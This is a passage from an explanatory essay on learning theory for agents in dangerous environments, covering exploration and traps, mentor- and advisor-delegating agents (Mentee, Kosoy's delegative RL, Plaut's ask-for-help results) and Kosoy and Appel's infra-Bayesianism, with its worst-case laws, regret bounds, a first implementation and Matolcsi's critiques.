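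The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it tried some course of action only nine times, although the opportunity kept coming back. There is a computable environment that matches the true one except that the tenth attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent's data are the same in both, so its behaviour is too. In the second environment it keeps passing up a value of 1 for something worse, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it must make the tenth attempt, and by the same argument the eleventh and all later ones.

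An agent that has to try everything will eventually be destroyed. If a dangerous course of action destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to destroy itself, though they accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program. This interpretation is more open to dispute than the mathematics, because an agent that had permanently removed every danger around it would also satisfy the theorem, and few people would call it incapacitated. The theorem also gives no timescale, so the destruction might come very late.

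It does show that a general guarantee of eventual success is a poor goal in a dangerous world. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He didn't test the idea, accepting that he might be missing out on a great deal.

For this reason, Cohen and colleagues consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable. In their example, a familiar action always gives a reward of ½. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and initially assigns probability ½ to the 0-forever case. Trying the second action in the first round, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. After a failed attempt in round 100, however, the probability of the 0-forever case is 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.456, less than the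 ½ from the familiar action, so a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring even though the second action might still give 1 in later rounds.

### Letting someone else explore

An agent can get evidence about actions it hasn't tried if someone who knows the dangers sometimes acts in its place. Cohen and colleagues propose such an agent, called Mentee. It normally follows its Bayes-optimal policy, but sometimes defers to a mentor, who picks the next action. The probability of deferring depends on how much Mentee expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy by watching the mentor for various lengths of time.

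Suppose Mentee's prior has finite entropy and gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded. Then the probability of deferring goes to zero, and the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's from the same position. The argument resembles the one for BayesExp. Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information from the mentor, so it eventually predicts correctly what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch if its own policy earned less.

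The experiments tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells containing walls, sources of reward, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, to which it deferred in about 7 per cent of steps.

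A mentor can correct a dogmatic prior by departing from π without coming to harm. But Mentee may never discover a good arm that the mentor doesn't pull, because it is only guaranteed to match the mentor. Mentee also isn't safe in general. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it may still enter a trap while following its own Bayes-optimal policy if it wrongly believes there is no trap.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, is meant to close this gap. It considers a set of the more probable world-models and chooses the policy with the best worst case across them. A larger set makes it more cautious. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent also defers to a mentor. It does so less and less often, and its value eventually reaches at least the mentor's. If it is pessimistic enough, it will with high probability avoid causing kinds of events that have never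 happened before. The design protects against a prior that puts too little weight on a real danger, but only if at least one of the agent's hypotheses models that danger.

### An advisor who knows the traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds regret against the best policy for the true environment, a more ambitious goal than matching a mentor. The setting has traps and never restarts. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor, and it sees what the advisor does.

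In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and it must take a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. It can otherwise be quite incompetent. For example, in a bandit problem, where no action does lasting harm, an advisor that pulls arms at random qualifies if ε is small enough.

The agent has a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and there are finitely many states and actions. As in Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis and follows its optimal policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on its list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls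 below a threshold.

The two-door example shows why this works. The agent considers two hypotheses. Either the left door is good and the advisor would go left, or the right door is good and the advisor would go right. Neither door is safe under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor goes left, which rules out the second hypothesis, so the agent now knows which environment it is in.

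For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the regret in each environment on the list is at most a constant times

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how costly a reversible mistake can be. The number of delegations is, with high probability, of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent becomes 10,000 times more patient, the limit on its regret falls to a tenth, and it delegates around ten times as often over a future 10,000 times as long.

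The bound on the agent's regret grows much faster with the number of hypotheses, N, than the bound on a predictor's extra log loss. If N rises from 2 to 200, the predictor's bound rises from 0.7 to 5.3 nats, while the agent's grows more than a thousandfold. To offset that growth, 1 − γ has to shrink by a factor of more than 10¹². The agent's bound is only an upper bound, and Kosoy expects other bounds to be possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions.

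Delegation protects the agent from both false and real threats. When the agent draws a hypothesis that recommends leaving π, it can't rule out that leaving leads to hell, so it delegates to the advisor. The advisor leaves π only if the threat is false, and then it eventually does, because leaving is optimal. The agent then sees that the threat was false.

The theorem assumes that the hypotheses start with equal weights, though, and the rule for discarding them could be dangerous with unequal ones. With a threshold of 0.05, an agent with the 99-to-1 prior would discard the true hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.01, before seeing any data. The true hypothesis must also be among those the agent considers. If every hypothesis wrongly allows the advisor to take some fatal action, the agent considers that action safe and may take it without asking.

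### Where would the advisor come from?

One objection is that relying on a reliable advisor assumes a lot. Kosoy replies that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge, and that people already have that knowledge for any task they can do. The problem is transferring it to the agent. Much of it is partly intuitive and hard to write down, so letting a person take over occasionally may be easier than specifying all the dangers in a prior.

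One critic objected that a person who acts sensibly alone may not do so when taking over from an AI system halfway through a plan. If the system has begun to build a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor can't tell which next step is safe. Kosoy accepted that this was a problem and suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the agent would treat as part of the environment. Since the advisor would never build a reactor without a written explanation, the agent wouldn't either. The critic thought this amounted to requiring that the system be transparent. Kosoy agreed, but thought it an advantage that the set-up would produce transparency without separate techniques. Nobody had yet turned the idea into a theorem.

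The assumption also leaves open how the advisor learned to avoid traps. Children rely on parents, and people inherit some knowledge through evolution, but as Kosoy acknowledges, this chain has to end somewhere. Kosoy tentatively suggests that humanity has lived in a fairly forgiving world, where a single person or small group could hardly do irreversible harm to everyone. The critic doubted that this was enough, noting that people have had to avoid nuclear war by thinking ahead, without trying it first. If the critic is right, a good advisor needs a good prior, at least about the dangers that nobody has survived.

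### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent needs a short list of complete hypotheses about the world. Benjamin Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can do without one if it can tell how similar two situations are, a result Plaut summarises in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. The environment may have unlimited states and irreversible actions, and it never restarts. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but it asks a mentor for help when the current state is unlike anything it has seen. The mentor shows it what to do in that state, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar states, less reliably as they become less similar.

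Over T rounds, the number of requests for help and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than T, so their averages per round go to zero. This holds for any Markov decision process that meets the similarity assumption, so the agent can't fail by leaving the true environment out of a prior. It can still fail if its notion of similarity is wrong, or if the mentor's behaviour is too complex to learn from examples.

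Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm has to compute similarity perfectly, which is unrealistic. The same group's experiments with the video game CoinRun show how hard judging similarity can be in practice. The agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When the coin lay elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the wall. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask for help. Asking when the agent's preferred action had a low probability worked better, but only moderately well.

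Without a mentor, the agent needs another source of safety. Liaw and Plaut (2026) let it abstain in any round and earn 0. Otherwise, it uses a policy it learned in training. When it abstains, it doesn't see what the policy would have earned. The policy earns a positive reward in familiar states but may do arbitrarily badly in very unfamiliar ones. The agent knows how unfamiliar each state is, and the reward can't change abruptly between similar states. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, trying the policy at distance 2 from a familiar state loses at most 2. The agent therefore explores only within a certain distance of familiar states, which is larger for longer runs. Its regret against the optimal choices grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

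This theorem assumes that each state comes independently from the same distribution, so a mistake can cause a large loss but can't affect what happens later. It therefore doesn't cover the locked door.

Kosoy's proposal of an expanding safety envelope does take the possibility of permanent harm into account. Under each hypothesis, certain actions count as safe in each state, and at least one of them is optimal in the long run. The agent chooses at random among the actions that are safe under all its remaining hypotheses. Its observations may rule out some hypotheses, which may add actions to this set. The agent repeats the process until it has found an optimal policy or can't expand the set any further.

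Someone might cross a frozen lake this way. All the hypotheses agree that the shore is safe, but they disagree about how far out the ice will hold. The walker drills near the shore, rules out the hypotheses on which the next stretch is too thin, steps onto it, and drills again. The method works only if safe places reveal enough about dangerous ones. Kosoy noted that, for a given prior, a computer can efficiently check whether the agent will run out of agreed actions, whereas checking whether an arbitrary prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard. Kosoy left open what regret bounds such an agent could satisfy.

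However, the envelope can't correct a dogmatic prior. If the agent believes that any departure from π leads to hell, it considers only π's actions safe. Following π never refutes this belief, so the set of safe actions never grows. To learn that the belief is false, the agent would have to risk departing from π itself or watch someone else do so.

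## How does Vanessa Kosoy's research programme use this difference?

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which Kosoy hopes will make it possible to prove that a particular AI design does what people want. Kosoy starts from AIXI and studies what such an agent can be guaranteed to achieve. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is the part of the agenda that deals with priors that exclude the truth.

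### Missing theorems and greater damage

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy says the standard guarantee for the realizable case is the merging of opinions. For priors that exclude the truth, Kosoy knows of guarantees only for ergodic environments, which settle into a stable long-run distribution. Kosoy finds this assumption unrealistic because a physical system that has settled in this way has reached thermodynamic equilibrium, and the interesting things happen before that.

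This is a little too strong for log loss, since dominance bounds a predictor's loss relative to every hypothesis in its list, whatever the source of the data. But that bound doesn't ensure that the forecasts converge.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that the non-realizable case has a rich theory for offline learning, where the learner fits a rule to a fixed set of examples, and for online learning, where it predicts one item at a time. Kosoy considers reinforcement learning the classical framework most relevant to agents, but says its non-realizable case is "much less understood". Appel and Kosoy make the same complaint in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (posted under the names Diffractor and Vanessa). Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result they found was Shalizi's, which depends on assumptions about the source of the data.

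This is a claim about what theorists have proved, and it doesn't imply that a wrong prior harms an agent more than it harms a predictor. A theorem may be missing because few people have looked for it, and an agent without a guarantee may still do well. The best evidence for greater harm comes from results such as Leike and Hutter's, but most of those concern priors that give the truth some weight, while Kosoy's argument is about priors that give it none.

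The two claims are still connected. The lower bounds for agnostic reinforcement learning imply that some guarantees that exist for predictors are missing for agents because they would be false.

### What is the agent's fault?

AIXI maximises expected reward over its prior, but it acts in only one environment. Kosoy therefore wants frequentist guarantees, which hold separately in each environment of a class. Without them, a theory can't specify which facts an agent can learn or how much data it needs. Kosoy also points out that evolution selected people for gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. This hints that some guarantee of good performance in unfamiliar environments is possible.

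*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three obstacles to such guarantees: traps, password-guessing games and non-realizability. Kosoy attributes the first two to the way theorists define the guarantees. When two environments reverse the rewards behind two locked doors, no policy has low regret in both, so an agent's failure to achieve this is a poor reason to redesign it.

The password game shows the same problem without a trap. In bandit problems, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy showed that regret grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how much there is to learn. The password game rules out a similar bound in richer environments. Lengthening the password from 20 digits to 30 increases the length of the environment's description and the time needed to get from one state to another by about half, but it multiplies the expected number of guesses by 1,024. No agent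 without inside knowledge could guess faster. Kosoy adds that finding better definitions is far from trivial in both cases.

Kosoy writes that the third difficulty, non-realizability, "might" be a problem with how the agent is defined. Suppose half of what an agent observes follows a simple rule and the other half is too complicated to model. A person would exploit the rule and ignore the rest. A Bayesian agent can't do this directly, because each of its hypotheses has to assign probabilities to everything the agent observes. Perhaps an agent with a different kind of hypothesis would do better.

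### Why expect the truth to be missing?

An agent has to calculate with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the world, which contains the agent itself and perhaps others like it. On AXRP, Kosoy describes this as "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". A Bayesian agent gives probability one to a false statement because all its hypotheses agree on it. (This has nothing to do with the threats in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.)

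Other agents make the problem worse. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation finishes. Even AIXI has the problem, since an environment that contains another AIXI is incomputable and therefore missing from its prior. Reflective oracles avoid the loop, but many such oracles exist, and all the agents must use the same one. Kosoy objects that this amounts to designing the agents centrally to be compatible.

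A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned whether a learner needs to be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function computes either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can find out which function it is with one query, by submitting a network of 50 points that are all connected to one another. The answer is 50 in the first case and 1 in the second.

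The reply is that the example is valid but contrived. To be useful, a class of hypotheses must be one that people can write down without already knowing everything about the universe, and it must be feasible for a learner to learn. Such a class is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the real universe.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's remedy began with prediction. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) studies a forecaster whose hypotheses about the source of its data are *incomplete models*. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set also contains every mixture of its members. For example, the model "every even-numbered bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which this is true with probability one. It includes every possible pattern of odd bits, computable or not. The forecaster can't be expected to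 learn the whole distribution, but its forecasts can come to reflect a property that the distribution has.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits. If the agent can compute those probabilities, it has again assumed that the odd bits are simple. With a set, the agent doesn't have to commit to any probabilities for them.

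An agent's hypotheses must also cover how the world responds to its actions. In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a set of environments, which gives a credal set of distributions over histories for each policy. The mathematics is done with these credal sets directly, because two different sets of environments can be indistinguishable in practice. Later work calls such a hypothesis a law. A law restricts the environment in some respects and leaves the rest open, without assigning it probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

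The agent evaluates a policy by its worst case under the law:

V(π, Λ) = min of V(π, μ) over all environments μ that Λ allows.

Infra-Bayesian writers attribute the choice of the worst environment to an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy but has to obey the law. The agent has a prior over laws, and the infra-Bayes-optimal policy maximises

Σ w(Λ) · V(π, Λ), summed over all laws Λ in the prior.

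The agent averages over laws, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst environment that each law allows. If every law allows only one environment, the formula is the ordinary Bayesian one.

Regret changes accordingly. Under a law Λ, it is the value of the best worst-case policy minus the worst-case value of the agent's own policy:

Reg(π, Λ) = max of V(σ, Λ) over all policies σ, minus V(π, Λ).

Suppose the true environment μ obeys Λ. The agent's real value is at least its worst case, so

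V(π, μ) ≥ max of V(σ, Λ) − Reg(π, Λ).

If the regret is small, the agent earns nearly as much as any agent could guarantee under Λ. The prior only needs to contain a law that μ obeys, not μ itself. The more that law specifies about rewards, the more useful the guarantee is.

In the earlier example of the irrelevant light, the Bayesian agent settled on the hypothesis that was right about the light and wrong about the arms, so it earned 0.4 a round instead of 0.6. We can replace its two hypotheses with two laws, one for each way of assigning the probabilities to the arms, neither of which constrains the light. The true environment obeys the law that is right about the arms, and under that law the agent can guarantee itself 0.6. An agent with low regret under both laws must therefore earn close to 0.6, however the light behaves.

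### Keeping track of what didn't happen

Updating the sets turned out to be harder than defining them. An agent that uses the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can abandon a good plan halfway through.

Diffractor and Vanessa give an example with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent's law allows both environments.

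Before the toss, the agent can compare two plans. If it always says "tails", it expects 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. If it names the side that came up, it expects 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25. Always saying "tails" is better.

Then the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this the same probability, so updating by Bayes' rule doesn't help the agent tell which one it is in. Either answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow the better plan.

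The agent can solve this by remembering what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts added, the worst case is 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0.5 for saying "tails", just as before the toss. The full theory therefore attaches a scale and an offset to each distribution, where the offset is the value of branches that the observations have ruled out.

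### A bet against a good predictor

Brittany Gelb uses a bet to argue for infra-Bayesianism in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. There are two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A player called Omega chooses which question to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is very good at predicting both the right answers and the other player's bets.

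Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the right answer. He thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain

½ · 1.1 − ½ · 1 = 0.05

from each bet, and he accepts. But whatever answers he would give, he is right about both questions only one time in four. In the other three cases, Omega can pick a question that he gets wrong. Bob's true average is

¼ · 1.1 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475.

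Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, gives the same probabilities to the right answers but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses the question. Her credal set contains every joint distribution that fits those probabilities, including the one in which Omega, whenever it can, picks a question she would get wrong. Her worst case is −0.475 if she bets and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses.

Bob mistakenly leaves out a dependence between his answers and Omega's choice. A Bayesian who gave enough weight to this kind of Omega would refuse too. Gelb acknowledges that Bob could avoid the mistake by giving up his assumption about causes, but considers the result an odd picture of the world. This seems a bit harsh, since that picture is correct in the example. The advantage of the credal set is that Ingrid doesn't have to think of the right dependence in advance.

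Ingrid's caution may also cost her money. If Omega chose the question at random, she would forgo 0.05 a round. If Omega were friendly and, whenever possible, picked a question she would get right, she would forgo 0.575. Over a long series of bets, she could learn that Omega is harmless if her prior also contained a law under which it is. With only the one law described here, she has nothing to learn and always refuses.

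On AXRP, Kosoy treats all environments that predict the agent as cases of non-realizability, because an agent can't fully model something that is modelling it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can take just the closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. Agents that take only the closed box end up richer, but an agent that considers the contents fixed will take both.

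Diffractor and Vanessa handle this with what they call the Nirvana trick. The law contains one environment for each possible prediction, with the prediction built in. If the agent contradicts the built-in prediction, it gets an enormous reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never chooses an environment where that would happen. The agent therefore only has to consider environments in which the prediction is right. It compares a full closed box with an empty one and takes only the closed box.

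### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

A class of laws is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, except that the agent's regret is measured against the policy with the best worst-case performance. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, by David Matolcsi, sets out the two main results.

The first concerns infra-bandits, in which a law gives each arm a fixed credal set, and Murphy chooses a distribution from the set each time the agent pulls that arm. Every class of infra-bandits is learnable. The simple method for ordinary bandits, which favours the arm with the best average so far, works here too. Suppose the true law guarantees an average reward of v from some arm. Murphy may give higher rewards on another arm for a while, and the agent will switch to it, but if that arm's average drops below v, the agent switches back. In the long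 run, its average reward is at least about v, whatever Murphy does.

The second result, by Kosoy, covers laws with finitely many hidden states, called infra-POMDPs. Each law allows a credal set over next states for each state and action. Classes of such laws are learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever Murphy does. As in the classical theory, infra-Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable learnable class if every law in it has positive prior weight.

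These laws give some protection against the blind spots described earlier. Suppose playing X incurs no loss, playing Y incurs a loss of 1, and each observation of a 1 adds a further loss of 10. If the environment produces the square-free sequence, a classical agent may play Y forever.

If the agent's law is that every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, with no restriction on the others, two thirds of the positions are open. Murphy can do the most harm to an agent that always plays X by filling them all with 1s, for an average loss of 6.67 a round. If the agent has the blind spot, Murphy can produce the square-free sequence instead. About 61 per cent of positions are square-free, so the agent loses an average of 6.08 a round from the observations plus 1 for playing Y, or 7.08 in total. The blind spot therefore increases the agent's worst-case loss by at least 0.41 a round, so an agent that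 has learned this law can't have it.

The law has to describe the sequence closely enough. If it fixed only every fourth bit, Murphy could fill three quarters of the positions with 1s, for a loss of 7.5 a round. Murphy would then do better to ignore the blind spot, and the regret bound wouldn't rule it out. Matolcsi thinks the theory's main hope is that a modest collection of laws might approximate every environment the agent is likely to meet. Nobody has shown that such a collection exists or defined exactly what it would have to cover.

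Learnability doesn't limit how long learning takes. In 2024 Kosoy proved regret bounds for an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits, where pulling one arm provides information about others. In general, the bound on total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, as it does for ordinary bandits.

In 2025 Appel and Kosoy extended a much broader theory, by Dylan Foster and colleagues, to hypotheses that are convex sets. The original theory calculates a decision-estimation coefficient for a class of hypotheses, which measures how much reward an agent must give up to tell them apart. This coefficient gives nearly tight regret bounds for a wide range of problems. Appel and Kosoy's bounds are somewhat looser. Their algorithm makes forecasts using a kind of betting market between hypotheses, then chooses actions that balance worst-case reward against expected information gain.

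### A first implementation

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. A credal set may contain infinitely many distributions, but only its corner points can affect the worst case, so the program stores only those. Aryal and colleagues tested the agent with a belief that had no Knightian uncertainty, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems.

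In their first real test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In the worst case, the first arm averages 0.7 while the second averages 0.4, so the agent gets 0.3 less per round than it would have from the first arm. An agent that always pulls the first arm can get as much as 0.5 less per round than it would have from the second.

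Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one corner of the permitted range. The first arm is better in only one corner, where it gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the second arm does so with probability 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm. They also note that their agent would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving more reward, because it has a single law and so nothing to learn. They consider this behaviour correct when an adversary may be setting the probabilities.

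Their version of Newcomb's problem has 1 dollar in the open box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the closed one. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and below that taking both is best. The agent chose correctly above and below this threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

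In the last test, one of two arms gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000 on each pull. The reported regrets imply that this chance is one in a hundred and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The Bayesian agents give some prior weight to the risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves open which kind of world it is in.

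| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, weight 0.99 on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, weight 0.01 on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, weight 0.01 on risky | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, weight 0.01 on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |
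| 1% risky | Thompson sampling, weight 0.01 on risky | 1.5% | 1.6 |

A bad prior gives the Bayesian agent high regret in risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this because it has no such prior weight to get wrong, but in mostly safe worlds its caution increases its regret. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a median of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

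The experiment doesn't test the problem that infra-Bayesianism was designed for, because the Bayesian agents' prior includes both kinds of world. The prior is badly weighted, but it doesn't exclude the truth. Giving the risky world moderately more weight would also have been enough to make the agents avoid the dangerous arm. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm pays more often, it expects 0.7 from that arm minus 10 times the probability that the world is risky. This falls below the other arm's payoff of 0.3 when that probability exceeds 4 per cent. The "trap" in the experiment is a danger that recurs with every pull, whereas a trap in Kosoy's sense does permanent harm.

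Aryal and colleagues also point out that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. This is a much weaker result than the √T growth in the theory, but the experiments compare the agent with the best policy for the true world, while the theory compares it with the policy with the best worst case under the law.

### Old failures in a new form

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps, and wasn't meant to. A law may allow just one environment, so the two environments with reversed doors count as two laws, and no policy has low regret under both. For the same reason, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is also a prior over laws. An infra-Bayes-optimal agent with this prior makes the same choices as a Bayes-optimal one, so it also obeys the threat of hell. A separate line of work in Kosoy's programme has the agent delegate dangerous choices to an advisor.

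False promises in Morse code can also return in the version for laws, where Matolcsi gives the agent a prior that favours laws of a particular form. These laws require Murphy to announce in Morse code that playing Y until a certain round will bring a long run of 0s, and then to keep the promise. No other law with much weight requires such messages. If Murphy could choose the bits freely, it would have no reason to use them for messages when a 1 makes the agent lose 10. The agent therefore concludes that Murphy is probably obliged to send the message and keep the promise, so it plays Y. When the promise fails, a new message restarts the cycle.

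This prior is as contrived as the one in the classical example. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent the deception, but a simplicity prior might also prevent it for an ordinary Bayesian agent. Matolcsi considers the two problems very similar.

A third weakness is specific to worst-case reasoning. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove adds 1 to its loss. Its law places no restriction on the weather and everything else, which may add up to 10 a round. One possible policy is to touch the stove whenever the weather is good. In the worst case the weather is always bad, so the agent never touches the stove and loses 10 a round. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, so this one has no regret under the law. If the weather is in fact good every day and adds only 4, the agent touches the stove every day and loses 5 a round. The regret bound allows this because the agent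 is still doing much better than the worst case.

One proposed remedy is to add laws that limit how bad everything else can be on average. Under a law that limits the other losses to 4 a round, touching the stove in good weather raises the worst case from 4 to 5, so the policy has a regret of 1. Matolcsi doubts that this works in general, because the law has to specify a period for the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad weather will violate every such law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law depends on the discount factor γ, and a class of such laws may no longer be learnable. For instance, under one such law the stove might start turning things to gold after burning the agent for half its life, which the agent can test only by being burned for that long.

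### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy first answered that an agent touches the stove because it is exploring, and that any agent has to explore to learn. Chemists who mixed substances to see what would happen may have looked foolish too, but their work led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that in his example the agent has already burned its hand many times. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee that the agent would leave the stove alone.

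Kosoy then conceded that the regret bound doesn't rule this behaviour out, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't behave that way. Such an algorithm would pick a hypothesis that fits the data and follow its best policy for a while. Provided that policy was sensible, the algorithm would touch the stove only if doing so was worthwhile under some plausible hypothesis.

To make "sensible" precise, Kosoy suggested requiring that a policy stay optimal when a little random noise is added to the law. With noise, good weather sometimes occurs even in the worst case, so a policy that touches the stove in good weather is no longer optimal. But Kosoy soon found a flaw in the proposal. An environment can obey two laws at once, one stricter than the other, and there may be no policy optimal for both. Under a law that leaves everything open, an agent should never give up a little reward for nothing.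 Under a stricter law, giving up that reward may bring better observations, and then the agent should do it.

Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch a hot stove from time to time, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit. Only an agent that already had a perfect model of its environment, one that predicted even the weather, could be certain of this.

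Matolcsi also doubted that anyone could find a collection of laws broad enough to be useful and small enough for an agent to handle. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. Deep learning has shown that fairly simple algorithms can do well in many domains, and Kosoy expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably in the form of such a prior.

In a more critical review from 2023, Matolcsi wrote that he had found surprisingly few of the results he was hoping for, which were proofs that infra-Bayesian agents have some desirable property that AIXI lacks. He thought this was because the questions are difficult and essentially two people had worked on them for a few years. In the discussion that followed, he counted the treatment of Newcomb's problem as a result that matters to people outside the theory, but he considered most of the other results,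 including those on bandits, internal to it.

Kosoy agreed that the bandit results are useful only as very simple models, but saw them as possible steps towards stronger regret bounds, and asked at what point such a bound would count as external. Kosoy intends infra-Bayesianism to be a component of a theory of agents, and so regards progress within it as progress towards that theory. The linear-bandit and decision-estimation bounds, which came after this exchange, extend the theory a good deal but don't settle which laws a realistic agent should start with.
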